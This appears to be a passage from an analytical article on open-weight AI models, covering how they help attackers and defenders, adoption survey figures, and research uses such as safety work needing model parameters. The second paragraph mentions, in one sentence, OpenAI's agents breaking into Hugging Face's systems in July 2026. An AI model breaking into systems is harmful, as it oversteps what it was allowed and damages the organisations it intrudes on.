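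The kind of harm also matters. An attacker who only has to meet a fixed standard, such as exploiting an old, unpatched weakness, can still do so after the leaders release better models. If the defender keeps improving, the better model may decide the outcome, and defenders can use the best closed models as well as the open ones. The performance effect can therefore protect a company that updates its systems every day while doing almost nothing for one that never updates them.

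Open weights can help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, and Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues in The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI considers this overstated. He says ransomware criminals can change tactics within a week, while a hospital cannot. They may both be right about different organisations, since Hugging Face has engineers who can set up such a model during an attack and most hospitals don't.

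Available models also aren't always put to use. In a survey of about 1,400 developers for Mozilla, 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent closed ones, but open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often. The most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure, at 27 per cent, while 17 per cent said the models weren't good enough. Criminals presumably struggle with installation and maintenance too, though they can tolerate more failures than a business.

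Restricting open weights would also hinder research. AISI uses them for safety work that requires access to a model's parameters. Lambert expects open models to have more influence on basic research and the gradual adoption of AI around the world than on any race for the best model. He writes that researchers in America and China used to run their experiments on Llama and now use Qwen. Yue and colleagues could compare models before and after reinforcement learning only because someone had released both sets of weights, and Thinking Machines could test LoRA only on models whose weights it could change.
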